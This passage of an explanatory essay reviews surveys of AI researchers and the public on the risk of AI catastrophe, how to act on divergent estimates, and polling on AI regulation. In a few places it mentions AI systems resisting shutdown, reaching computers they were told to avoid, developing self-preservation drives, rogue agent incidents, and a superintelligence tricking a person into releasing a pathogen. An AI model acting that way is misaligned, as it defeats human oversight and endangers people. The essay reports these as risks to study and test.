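In the race example, a government's best choice depended on whether it put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, 4% or 10%. Estimates from famous AI researchers differ too much to show which figure it should use. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists public estimates from under 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yoshua Bengio at 20% and Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20%. Such lists include only people who have spoken out, so they probably overrepresent strong opinions. Some of the estimates are for human extinction and others for lesser disasters. Surveys are a better guide to opinion across the field, although their results also vary widely.

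### The 2023 survey of AI authors

The best-known figure comes from a survey by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023 they contacted everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They offered $50 for taking part and described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Of those contacted, 2,778 people (15%) responded.

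Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Nearly all also estimated the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For that question they had to assume such machines would exist one day.

| Outcome | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
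| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as in the first row, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| High-level machine intelligence turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 5% | 9% | 38% |

A median of 5% means that at least half of the respondents gave 5% or more and at least half gave 5% or less. The mean is higher, at 16%, because a minority gave very high numbers. Journalists mostly used the median and reported a 5% chance of extinction.

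About 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

The second row of the table shows how much wording matters. Losing control of AI is one of several ways AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall. Yet respondents' median estimate for it was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned them at random, so the wording is the most likely explanation.

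These results are now dated. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 she still described the new results as "coming soon" (Grace 2025, in *FAQ*, a reply to critics of the method).

### The dispute over the survey

Several researchers criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would outperform people at everything, so almost any answer could support an alarming conclusion. His description fits the question in the last row of the table, but the three extinction questions don't contain that assumption, and their medians were no lower.

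Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions never specified how AI would wipe anyone out. Grace acknowledges that she can't tell how much of the 5% is for literal extinction and how much is for disempowerment, and she suspects that many researchers are more concerned about outcomes other than extinction.

Critics also objected that Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, has received funding from groups linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity. Grace replied that this kind of work is easy to fund, so she has little reason to please any particular donor, and that much of the money went on paying respondents in order to reduce bias.

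The low response rate is a more serious problem. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern. Grace's best evidence against this comes from respondents who said they had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%, and they are unlikely to have taken part to promote a cause. Only about 10% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction.

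But if people who have hardly thought about a question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not reflect much analysis. Dietterich told Scientific American that he doubted most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis. They might have chosen a small round number to mean "unlikely". Grace thinks that someone who meant a tiny fraction of a percent would have typed 0 or 1 instead of 5.

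Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply, and noted that the organisers had left out the main AI ethics conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed version of the study by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that seniority made little difference to the estimates, but the omission of the ethics conferences is still a gap.

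### Why another survey found only 3%

A larger survey by a team at University College London (UCL) produced very different results. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers to take part in June 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3.4% of the answers were about existential risk. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

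In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, one of the team's own accounts, Karanam concludes that the survey results suggest they are not. That goes further than the data support, because someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also leaves out closely related answers. Another 4.0% were about keeping AI aligned with human values or under human control, 1.6% were about unspecified safety problems and 1.0% were about humans losing their agency. Together with the 3.4%, these come to 10% at most, since one answer could fall into several categories.

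The two surveys are compatible. Grace and colleagues asked researchers for a probability, whereas O'Donovan and colleagues measured something closer to how readily a risk comes to mind. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern various scenarios deserved, false information came top, as it did in the other survey, with 86% of respondents choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Many researchers apparently think a catastrophe is possible, but it isn't the first risk they think of. A minister who talks to a typical AI researcher may therefore never hear about extinction unless the minister brings it up.

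O'Donovan and colleagues object to asking researchers for probabilities, arguing that it treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. But a single open question also hides some of what researchers think, because it leaves out everyone's second-greatest worry. The UCL survey is also weaker evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. Its stated response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the team analysed responses from only about 4% of the people invited.

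### Who counts as an expert

Estimates also depend on whom the organisers ask. The first four rows below come from surveys that Grace and colleagues ran or review.

| Group | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Authors at two AI conferences, surveyed in 2019 | "extremely bad" result of high-level machine intelligence | 2% |
| AI experts in a forecasting study, 2022 | extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
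| AI authors, 2023 | extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| People working on existential risk, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | extinction or similar disempowerment | about 50% |

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they earned that record on questions that resolved within a few years, and most of them don't work on AI. They were also asked a narrower question, which left out disempowerment.

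The 25% figure comes from 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in AI safety and related fields and agreed to have their answers published. Their mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. People who think the risk is negligible rarely work on reducing it, so this result isn't representative of AI researchers in general. But the attendees have probably thought about the question for longer than almost anyone else in the table.

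The experts did not all mean the same thing by disempowerment. One put the chance of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance that humans would permanently lose power, in a future that might not be bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if AI systems were in charge but human preferences still shaped what happened.

The Harvard audience were not experts, but their answers show how self-selection can affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted a question from Grace and colleagues' survey and found a median ten times as high as theirs before the event began. Part of the difference may be due to changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress. But people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to be worried about it already.

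### Tools and agents

Two well-informed researchers can differ by a factor of a thousand in their estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe, known in slang as "P(doom)". In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tried to explain this by asking 111 people with training or work experience in machine learning about their underlying beliefs.

The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch off a misbehaving system, and that the catastrophic risks are overstated. Those in the other cluster saw advanced AI as an agent that might be uncontrollable, and expected it to develop drives for self-preservation and control. Of all respondents, 35% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", and 51% expected such drives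 to emerge.

Field also tested how well people knew the basic ideas of AI safety. One is instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field's abstract says only 21% had heard of it, but in the detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) A third were similarly unfamiliar with the alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue what people want.

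Experts familiar with AI safety research were more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn a system off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence that learning about AI safety makes experts more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the view that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. It could also arise because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had each participant read a short passage, in most cases a warning about advanced technology, and their views changed little. A few pages may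 be too little to change anyone's mind, but the result doesn't support the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. The sample was also small, and it included fellows from the AI safety programme that funded the work.

### Disagreement about how it would happen

Two experts who put the risk of catastrophe at 10% might still want different treaties. One who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a virus might want controls on laboratories and on access to certain models. Another who fears that AI itself will escape control might want limits on training more capable systems, whoever uses them.

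Experts disagree about the virus scenario. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, imagined a superintelligent system tricking a human into building and releasing a pathogen. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate in microbiology, thought this would most likely fail. Making a working virus requires getting many steps and conditions right, and he pointed out that drug design would be easy if a good blueprint were enough. Larsen and Xing seem to disagree mainly about how far intelligence can replace trial and error in the physical world. A superintelligent system would presumably need fewer experiments than a human team, but nobody knows how many fewer.

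Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, raised a more basic objection when she told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable and that predictions of extinction are too vague to qualify. Nobody would survive to confirm such a prediction, but researchers can test some of the steps towards extinction, such as whether AI systems resist being shut down or gain access to computers they were told to leave alone. Sceptics can reasonably ask people who warn of extinction which test results would lower their estimates of the risk.

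In September, Hinton told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% did not seem unreasonable to him, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance above 10%.

### Disagreement about timing

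Some researchers who accept that very advanced AI would be dangerous think it is too far off to matter. In his survey, Field defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of his respondents, 42% agreed that AGI was "too far away to be worth worrying about", and only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to lead to AGI, though the term had no single agreed definition.

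Forecasts of timing are at least as sensitive to wording as forecasts of extinction. Grace and colleagues' respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, the 50% date was 2116. Attendees at the February 2026 summit gave a median of 2033 for AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy.

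The 2023 respondents greatly underestimated AI's progress in at least one field. They expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Less than three years later, by September 2026, AI was already answering mathematical questions that had been open for decades (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). This weakens the argument that there is plenty of time to find out whether AI will be dangerous, though it doesn't show that it will be.

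In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), the sceptics Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but argue that its effects on society will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, and open-ended ones where it can't. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. They want institutions to reform, and think the most neglected protection is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

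If they are right, governments have more time than Hinton fears and should spend more of it preparing for many kinds of harm than limiting what AI can do. Their argument depends on people continuing to control how quickly AI spreads, so it would be less reassuring about a system that could copy itself or break into networks without an organisation adopting it first.

### Where agreement is wider

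A minority (38%) of Grace and colleagues' respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome when asked to assume that high-level machine intelligence would be built. People who want a treaty sometimes claim that experts already agree, which this result doesn't show. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites it as part of its evidence for "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed.

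The claim is easier to defend if "addressed" only means "taken seriously". In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and only 17% thought that safety work often wastes time. Yet 43% thought that catastrophic risks were overstated. Since 77% and 43% add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have held both views. The two are compatible, because a person can find the warnings exaggerated and still want someone to work on the problem.

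Grace and colleagues found that 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. O'Donovan and colleagues report that two-thirds of their respondents would hold the creators of AI systems responsible for what those systems do. They also cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, who, like the public, wanted more regulation.

Researchers agreed much less about slowing down. Grace and colleagues asked them which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic. About 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. The question told them to assume that any change would affect all projects equally, so fear of losing a race to China should not have influenced their answers.

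Opinion may have shifted since the 2023 survey. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions and may have used different samples, so they don't show how many people changed their minds. But a government can no longer cite the 2023 figures as proof that most AI researchers oppose a slowdown.

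### Acting on an average

Suppose half of the experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1%, the other half put it at 25%, and a government can't tell which half is right. The government could act on the average, which is 13%.

The race example counted a catastrophe as a loss of 100. Suppose that a limit on AI causes a loss of 2 and halves the risk of catastrophe (these numbers are also invented). On average the limit prevents a loss of 50 times the probability of catastrophe, so it is worthwhile if that probability is above 4%. If the risk is 1%, the limit prevents an average loss of only 0.5, so it isn't worthwhile. If the risk is 25%, it prevents an average loss of 12.5. Suppose half of the experts put the risk at 1% and half at 25%. A government that gives both groups equal weight expects the limit to prevent a loss of 6.5, so it should adopt the limit even though half of the experts think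 it isn't worthwhile. The limit would be worthwhile as long as more than one expert in eight was in the 25% group.

The median estimate can be low even when many experts think the risk is high. If 51 out of 100 experts put the risk of catastrophe at 1% and the other 49 put it at 25%, the median would be 1% and the mean nearly 13%. A minister who saw only the median might reject a proposed limit on AI.

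Sceptics can reply that the average gives too much weight to the people with the highest estimates. If the optimistic half said 0.01% instead of 1%, their estimate would be a hundred times lower, but the average would only fall from 13% to 12.5%. Some forecasters prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds. A 1% risk is odds of 1 to 99 and a 25% risk is odds of 1 to 3, so the geometric mean is about 1 to 17, or 5.5%. With 0.01% in place of 1%, it is about 0.6%, well below the 4% needed to justify the limit.

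Which method is better depends on why the experts disagree. Averaging odds makes sense if everyone is making a noisy estimate from similar evidence. If one group understands AI correctly and the other doesn't, the simple average makes more sense, because the government is in effect betting on which group is right. Field's two clusters look more like the second case.

A more radical reply is that the numbers are too unreliable to average by any method. Grace and colleagues describe a study in which college graduates gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing the odds of rare events such as being killed by lightning. Grace responds that she knows of only one study with this result, and that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give estimates similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who haven't. Still, the 13% figure is less reliable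 than an engineer's estimate of how often a bridge will fail.

But unreliable estimates are not in themselves a reason to do nothing. In the example, a government that rejects the limit is assuming that the risk is below 4%, and it has no better evidence for that than its critics have for a risk of 13%.

The costs and effects of a limit are just as uncertain. If it cut the risk by a tenth instead of a half, it would be worthwhile only if the risk were above 20%, so the average estimate of 13% would not justify it. The threshold would also be 20% if the limit still halved the risk but cost 10, for example because it delayed new medicines. If a limit put less careful developers ahead, it could increase the risk, and then no estimate would justify it. Some of the apparent disagreement about the danger may be disagreement about whether limits work.

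### Should governments wait for better evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. AI can advance faster than scientists can gather evidence about its risks. Governments that act early may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary. Those that wait for strong evidence may be unprepared when a danger arrives, or find that it is too late to do anything about it.

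With the same invented numbers, waiting is slightly better than acting now if research would reveal which half of the experts was right and the government could then decide. Adopting the limit now gives an average net benefit of 4.5, the 6.5 it saves minus the 2 it costs. If the government waits, half the time the answer would be 25%, and it would adopt the limit for a net benefit of 10.5. The other half of the time it would do nothing, for a net benefit of zero. The average net benefit of waiting is therefore 5.25.

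This assumes the answer arrives in time. If the risk really is 25%, a limit adopted after waiting might come too late to help. Once the chance of that is higher than about one in seven, acting now is better. So an official who wants to wait has to believe that the experts will find out who is right, and that they will very probably do so before the danger arrives.

Experts' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023, even though AI went from beating people at board games to writing essays and computer code in that time. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to find out whose predictions deserve more weight. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on insider.gr, it asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI and later checks them. In the spring of 2026 it also asked about an AI catastrophe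 that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. People who are good at predicting next year's AI may not be good at predicting catastrophes, but their record would be a better reason to trust them than how well known they are.

Governments could also choose something between a permanent limit and no limit, such as Scholefield and colleagues' conditional treaty. Experts who put the risk at 1% and at 25% could both support it if they agreed in advance on which test results should stop a project, because the optimists would expect those results never to appear. They would still have to agree on what to do if a test was inconclusive. Since treaties usually take years to negotiate, governments would have to start talks before they had the evidence that would trigger a pause.

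## What does the public know, and how much does it care?

Elected governments might start talks before the experts agree if enough voters pressed them to, but awareness of the warnings alone may not be enough to make voters do so. People who know about the warnings may not believe them. Those who believe them may seldom worry about AI, or may vote on other issues that matter more to them, yet still tell pollsters that the government should regulate AI.

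Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He also mentioned *The Terminator*, a film in which robots turn on humanity, and said he didn't know where AI would end up. He has clearly heard the idea that AI could kill everyone, and may half believe it, but he worries more about his job.

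Two polls from April 2023 show how much these measures can differ. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, polled 2,444 American adults. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce the risk of human extinction, surveyed 300 Americans. Both recruited people through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money.

| Measure | Americans' answers in April 2023 | Share |
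|---|---|---|
| Awareness | named AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction within 100 years | 12% |
| Belief | picked AI from a list as the single likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |
| Belief | thought AI at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 10 years | 9% |
| Belief | thought the same about the next 50 years | 22% |
| Worry | worried at least "a fair amount" in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
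| Support | favoured a pause on some AI research | 51% |
| Support | favoured a federal agency for AI like the one that approves medicines | 70% |

People could have quoted the 4% as evidence that Americans were unconcerned, or the 70% as evidence of the opposite. A YouGov poll from around the same time found even higher belief. It asked about extinction without setting a time limit, and 44% of respondents said AI was very or somewhat likely to cause it.

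### How many people think of AI unprompted?

Since December 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked people to list, in order of probability, three events they believe could cause human extinction within the next 100 years. The question doesn't mention AI. An answer counts as awareness of AI risk if it includes AI or something similar, such as "robots" or "computers", but "technology" is too vague to count. The latest results are in *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* ("xrisk" means existential risk).

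| Survey | Named AI | Sampling error | Likely range for the change since the last survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points | |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points | 0 to 10 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points | −2 to 8 points |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±5 points | 3 to 15 points |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5 points | 3 to 17 points |

The last two columns come from the standard formula for random samples, not from the Observatory. The formula gives the standard error of a share p among n people as the square root of p(1 − p)/n. For 34% of 300 people, this is the square root of 0.34 × 0.66/300, or about 2.7 percentage points. Pollsters usually multiply the standard error by 1.96 to get a range that would contain the true figure in 95% of samples, here 5.4 points either way.

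A change between two surveys is less certain than either result, because both contain error. The latest rise, from December 2025 to August 2026, was 10 points. The two surveys have standard errors of about 2.5 and 2.7 points, which combine to 3.7 (the square root of the sum of their squares). Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 7.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval for the rise is about 3 to 17 points.

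Awareness has almost certainly risen since 2022, because chance alone would hardly ever turn 7% into 34%. The Observatory also thinks the rise has sped up, but calls this conclusion somewhat speculative. The share grew by 1.25 points a month in 2026, compared with 0.45 points a month over the previous 20 months, but the samples are so small that the underlying rates could be the same. The Observatory suspects that faster AI progress and a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents drove the latest increase.

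### Errors that a bigger sample wouldn't fix

The formula assumes that every American adult had the same chance of taking part. But people sign up to Prolific themselves, and those who do may spend more time online and hear more about AI than other adults. As an invented example, suppose that 46% of heavy internet users would name AI, compared with 16% of everyone else. If heavy users made up 60% of the panel but only 30% of the population, the survey would find 34% when the true figure was 25%. Surveying 30,000 people from the same panel would reduce the random error but not this nine-point gap.

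Other pollsters try to correct for this. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 people from an online panel, set quotas for traits including age, race and internet use, and then gave more weight to answers from groups that were still under-represented. Rethink Priorities made a similar adjustment with a statistical model. The Observatory describes no such correction. Even a good correction can fail if, among people of the same age, education and internet use, those who join survey panels think differently about AI from those who don't.

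Weighting also makes results less precise, because they depend more heavily on a few people's answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a "design effect" of 1.68 for a survey of 1,330 adults, which means that weighting and other features of the design raised the variance by 68%. The simple formula would give a margin of error of 2.7 points, and multiplying by the square root of 1.68 raises it to 3.5. If weighting had the same effect on the Observatory's surveys, the range for the latest rise would be about 1 to 19 points.

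The Observatory has a stake in the result, because rising awareness suggests that its campaign is working. Its director, Otto Barten, also co-wrote the proposal for a conditional AI safety treaty with Scholefield and Martin. But the Observatory has used the same question throughout, and it acknowledges that some participants contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously. It also says that the 34% is not very meaningful by itself. The trend is better evidence than any single year's figure, provided that the people who use Prolific haven't changed much since 2022.

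The measure probably misses some people who are aware of the risk. As readers of the Observatory's December post pointed out, someone may know that scientists fear AI and still think nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are more likely to cause extinction. The Observatory doubted that this affected the results much. A question that lists possible answers gives a higher figure, though it measures something slightly different. When the communications firm Narrative Strategies showed voters a list of concerns about AI in June 2026, 46% ticked "humans losing control of powerful AI systems". Misinformation and scams came first, with 59%. Some of the 46% may never have thought about losing control of AI until they saw it on the list.

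### What people say when pollsters ask about rules

The large polls agree that most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In the AP-NORC poll of late September, 64% said so, 27% thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, pay for their joint polls themselves, as the methods notes from AP-NORC (2026) show for July. In February, 63% gave the same answer in the Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). Pew takes no position on policy, and its main funder is a charity, the Pew Charitable Trusts. In Pew's poll, 16% weren't sure, compared with almost nobody in AP-NORC's, so the two-thirds figure doesn't seem to depend on pushing undecided people to pick a side.

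In 2023 a smaller share, 49%, thought development was too fast, according to the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies attitudes to AI. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) found that although far more adults use chatbots than in 2024, more of them expect AI to harm society than to benefit it. Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes became less favourable this year after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

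Republicans and Democrats may be moving apart on whether AI is advancing too quickly. In a poll by YouGov (2026) for The Economist at the end of May, 66% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said it was. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, about half of Republicans and three-quarters of Democrats said so. Trump rejected calls for a slowdown between the two polls, but they used different methods, so the change may not be due to him.

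Support for particular measures depends on how pollsters word the question. When the Sentience Institute asked people whether they supported regulation that slows AI development, 71% said they did. When it asked whether they opposed such regulation, 37% said they did. The two figures add up to 108%, so at least 8% of people seem ready to agree with whichever version they hear. True support is probably between 63% and 71%, which is still a majority.

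Public support for a pause is harder to judge because it varies with the wording of the question. In April 2023 YouGov found 58 to 61% in favour, depending on the wording. Rethink Priorities, whose question mentioned that some technology leaders disagreed, found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. The Future of Life Institute (2025), Aguirre's campaign group, paid for its own poll and found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. That proposal is hard to reject without seeming to favour unsafe AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 2,051 adults in mid-September, in which most respondents worried that AI would harm people by acting on its own and wanted to slow it down, but very few wanted to stop it altogether.

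Most respondents to the CBS poll also wanted the United States to develop AI faster than China. It isn't clear how the United States could slow down and stay ahead unless China slowed down too. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. About 80% chose careful development and 20% chose rapid development. Fox's audience and owners are mostly conservative, so a wish to promote AI regulation is unlikely to explain the result.

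Polls by campaigners and by news organisations therefore show the same general direction of opinion, but they are weaker evidence of what people think about a binding limit. "Careful development" could mean an international treaty with inspections or a few more tests before release. Rethink Priorities warned that AI was so new to most respondents that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", made up on the spot because a pollster asked.

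### Few people put AI first

Estimates of how much the public cares about an issue also depend on how the question is asked. In the autumn of 2026, Pew asked registered voters to rate 16 issues one at a time, so they could call as many as they liked "very important" to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). The Associated Press asked roughly 100,000 voters in the November midterms which factors had been "crucial" to them (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows*). Echelon Insights (2026), a polling firm, made voters choose the country's biggest issue and then the second biggest. Each month, Gallup asks people to name the most important problem facing the country in their own words (*Most Important Problem*).

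| How people answered | AI | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| Called it "very important" to their vote (Hartig, October) | 44% | 84% |
| Called it a "crucial" factor (Los Angeles Times, November) | about 25% | about 90%, including "major" |
| Chose it as one of the two biggest issues (Echelon Insights, June) | 4% | 46% |
| Chose it as the biggest issue (Echelon Insights, June) | 1% | 29% |
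| Named it in their own words (Gallup, to September) | 1% or less | 17% |

Many people express concern about AI when a poll lets them do so for any number of issues, but very few name it when they have to choose. Even in Pew's poll, AI ranked eleventh of 16 issues. Gallup's 1% includes every answer about the advance of computers and technology, and the figure did not rise above that in any month, even after the summer's incidents.

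These figures are for AI as a whole, so a voter who called AI crucial may have been thinking of jobs, children's use of chatbots or a data centre near home. None of the polls measures how many people vote on catastrophic risk, but the number must be smaller.

### Why support doesn't turn into votes

People can tell a pollster they favour regulation without giving anything up, but voting on AI means giving up some influence over every other issue. About four in ten midterm voters in the AP's survey named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves at most about three in ten for all other issues combined. Voters were already paying more for petrol and groceries, whereas a catastrophe from AI might never happen.

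People can also believe in a danger without thinking about it much. In June 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 adults for the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 15%, three times the median AI researchers gave that October for extinction or similar disempowerment. Yet 68% of the same respondents worried only a little or not at all about AI's negative effects. Anyone who seriously believed there was a 15% chance of everyone dying would presumably worry more, so the probabilities may have been guesses. The mean was 26%, but the most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of the population would have said exactly zero.

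In the April poll, people's worry about AI depended more on whether they expected it to do net harm than on whether they expected it to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that people find losing a job easier to imagine than the end of humanity, and may feel they can do something about job loss. This would help explain why Theusch worries more about self-driving trucks.

Voters have also had trouble telling the parties apart on AI. In July, 51% of adults told Pew that they agreed with neither party's AI policies (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*). About four in ten trusted neither party on AI in the September AP-NORC poll. A voter who cares a lot about AI but sees no difference between the candidates will choose on other grounds. AI might matter more in an election where one candidate clearly supported limits and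 the other opposed them. Voters show signs of such a divide, since 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters told Pew that AI was very important to their vote.

In a Quinnipiac University poll, nearly three-quarters of voters said they would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported stricter guardrails for AI, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). This suggests that the parties are missing an opportunity, but the question covered only AI. Someone who says yes may still prefer a candidate with worse views on AI and better ones on taxes. The same poll found that nearly three-quarters of voters, and 55% of Republicans, would oppose an AI data centre in their own community. This opposition may be easier to turn into votes, because people can see the building and a local council can refuse it.

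### Beyond the United States

In June 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026). Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries that Pew surveyed, which matters because a treaty needs more than American support. The question was about daily life in general, so the answers cover much more than catastrophe.

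Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that Gallup asked about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries to name their country's most important problem, between March and October 2025. The top answers in Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) were the economy, work, governance and safety, meaning things like crime and security. The low salience of AI is therefore not unique to American politics, although the interviews took place before the incidents of 2026.

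There is less evidence from China. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos recruits online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. They may also be reluctant to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Someone can like AI products and still fear superintelligence, so the survey doesn't measure how many Chinese people are aware of catastrophic risk. It also doesn't measure how much their opinions would matter to leaders who don't face competitive elections.

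### Can low awareness explain inaction?

Low awareness cannot be the main reason governments have been slow to negotiate if it works by keeping public support low. In April 2023, only 12% of Americans in the Observatory's survey named AI as a likely cause of extinction, but 70% in the Rethink Priorities poll wanted a federal regulator. Most supporters of regulation evidently didn't need to see AI as a likely cause of extinction. Even now, the 34% who name AI can make up at most about half of the 64% who think it is developing too fast.

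People slightly overestimated how many others feared extinction from AI when Rethink Priorities asked them to guess what share of Americans thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. The median guess was 13%, and the poll's own estimate was 9%, so at that time there was no hidden majority of people who were worried but thought few others were. Nobody seems to have repeated the question since the summer of 2026, and the answer might be different now.

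Awareness could still matter by making the issue more salient, because nobody votes on a danger they have never heard of. A small rise in salience can win a politician more votes than a large rise in support. Suppose, using invented numbers, that among 1,000 voters, 700 favour a limit on AI, 200 oppose it and 100 are undecided. If 3% of supporters and 12% of opponents care enough to switch their vote over it, a candidate who backs the limit gains 21 votes and loses 24. If every undecided voter came to support the limit, and 3% of them would switch too, the candidate would gain 24 votes and break even. If instead the share of the original supporters willing to switch rose to 4%, the candidate would gain 28 votes and come out four ahead.

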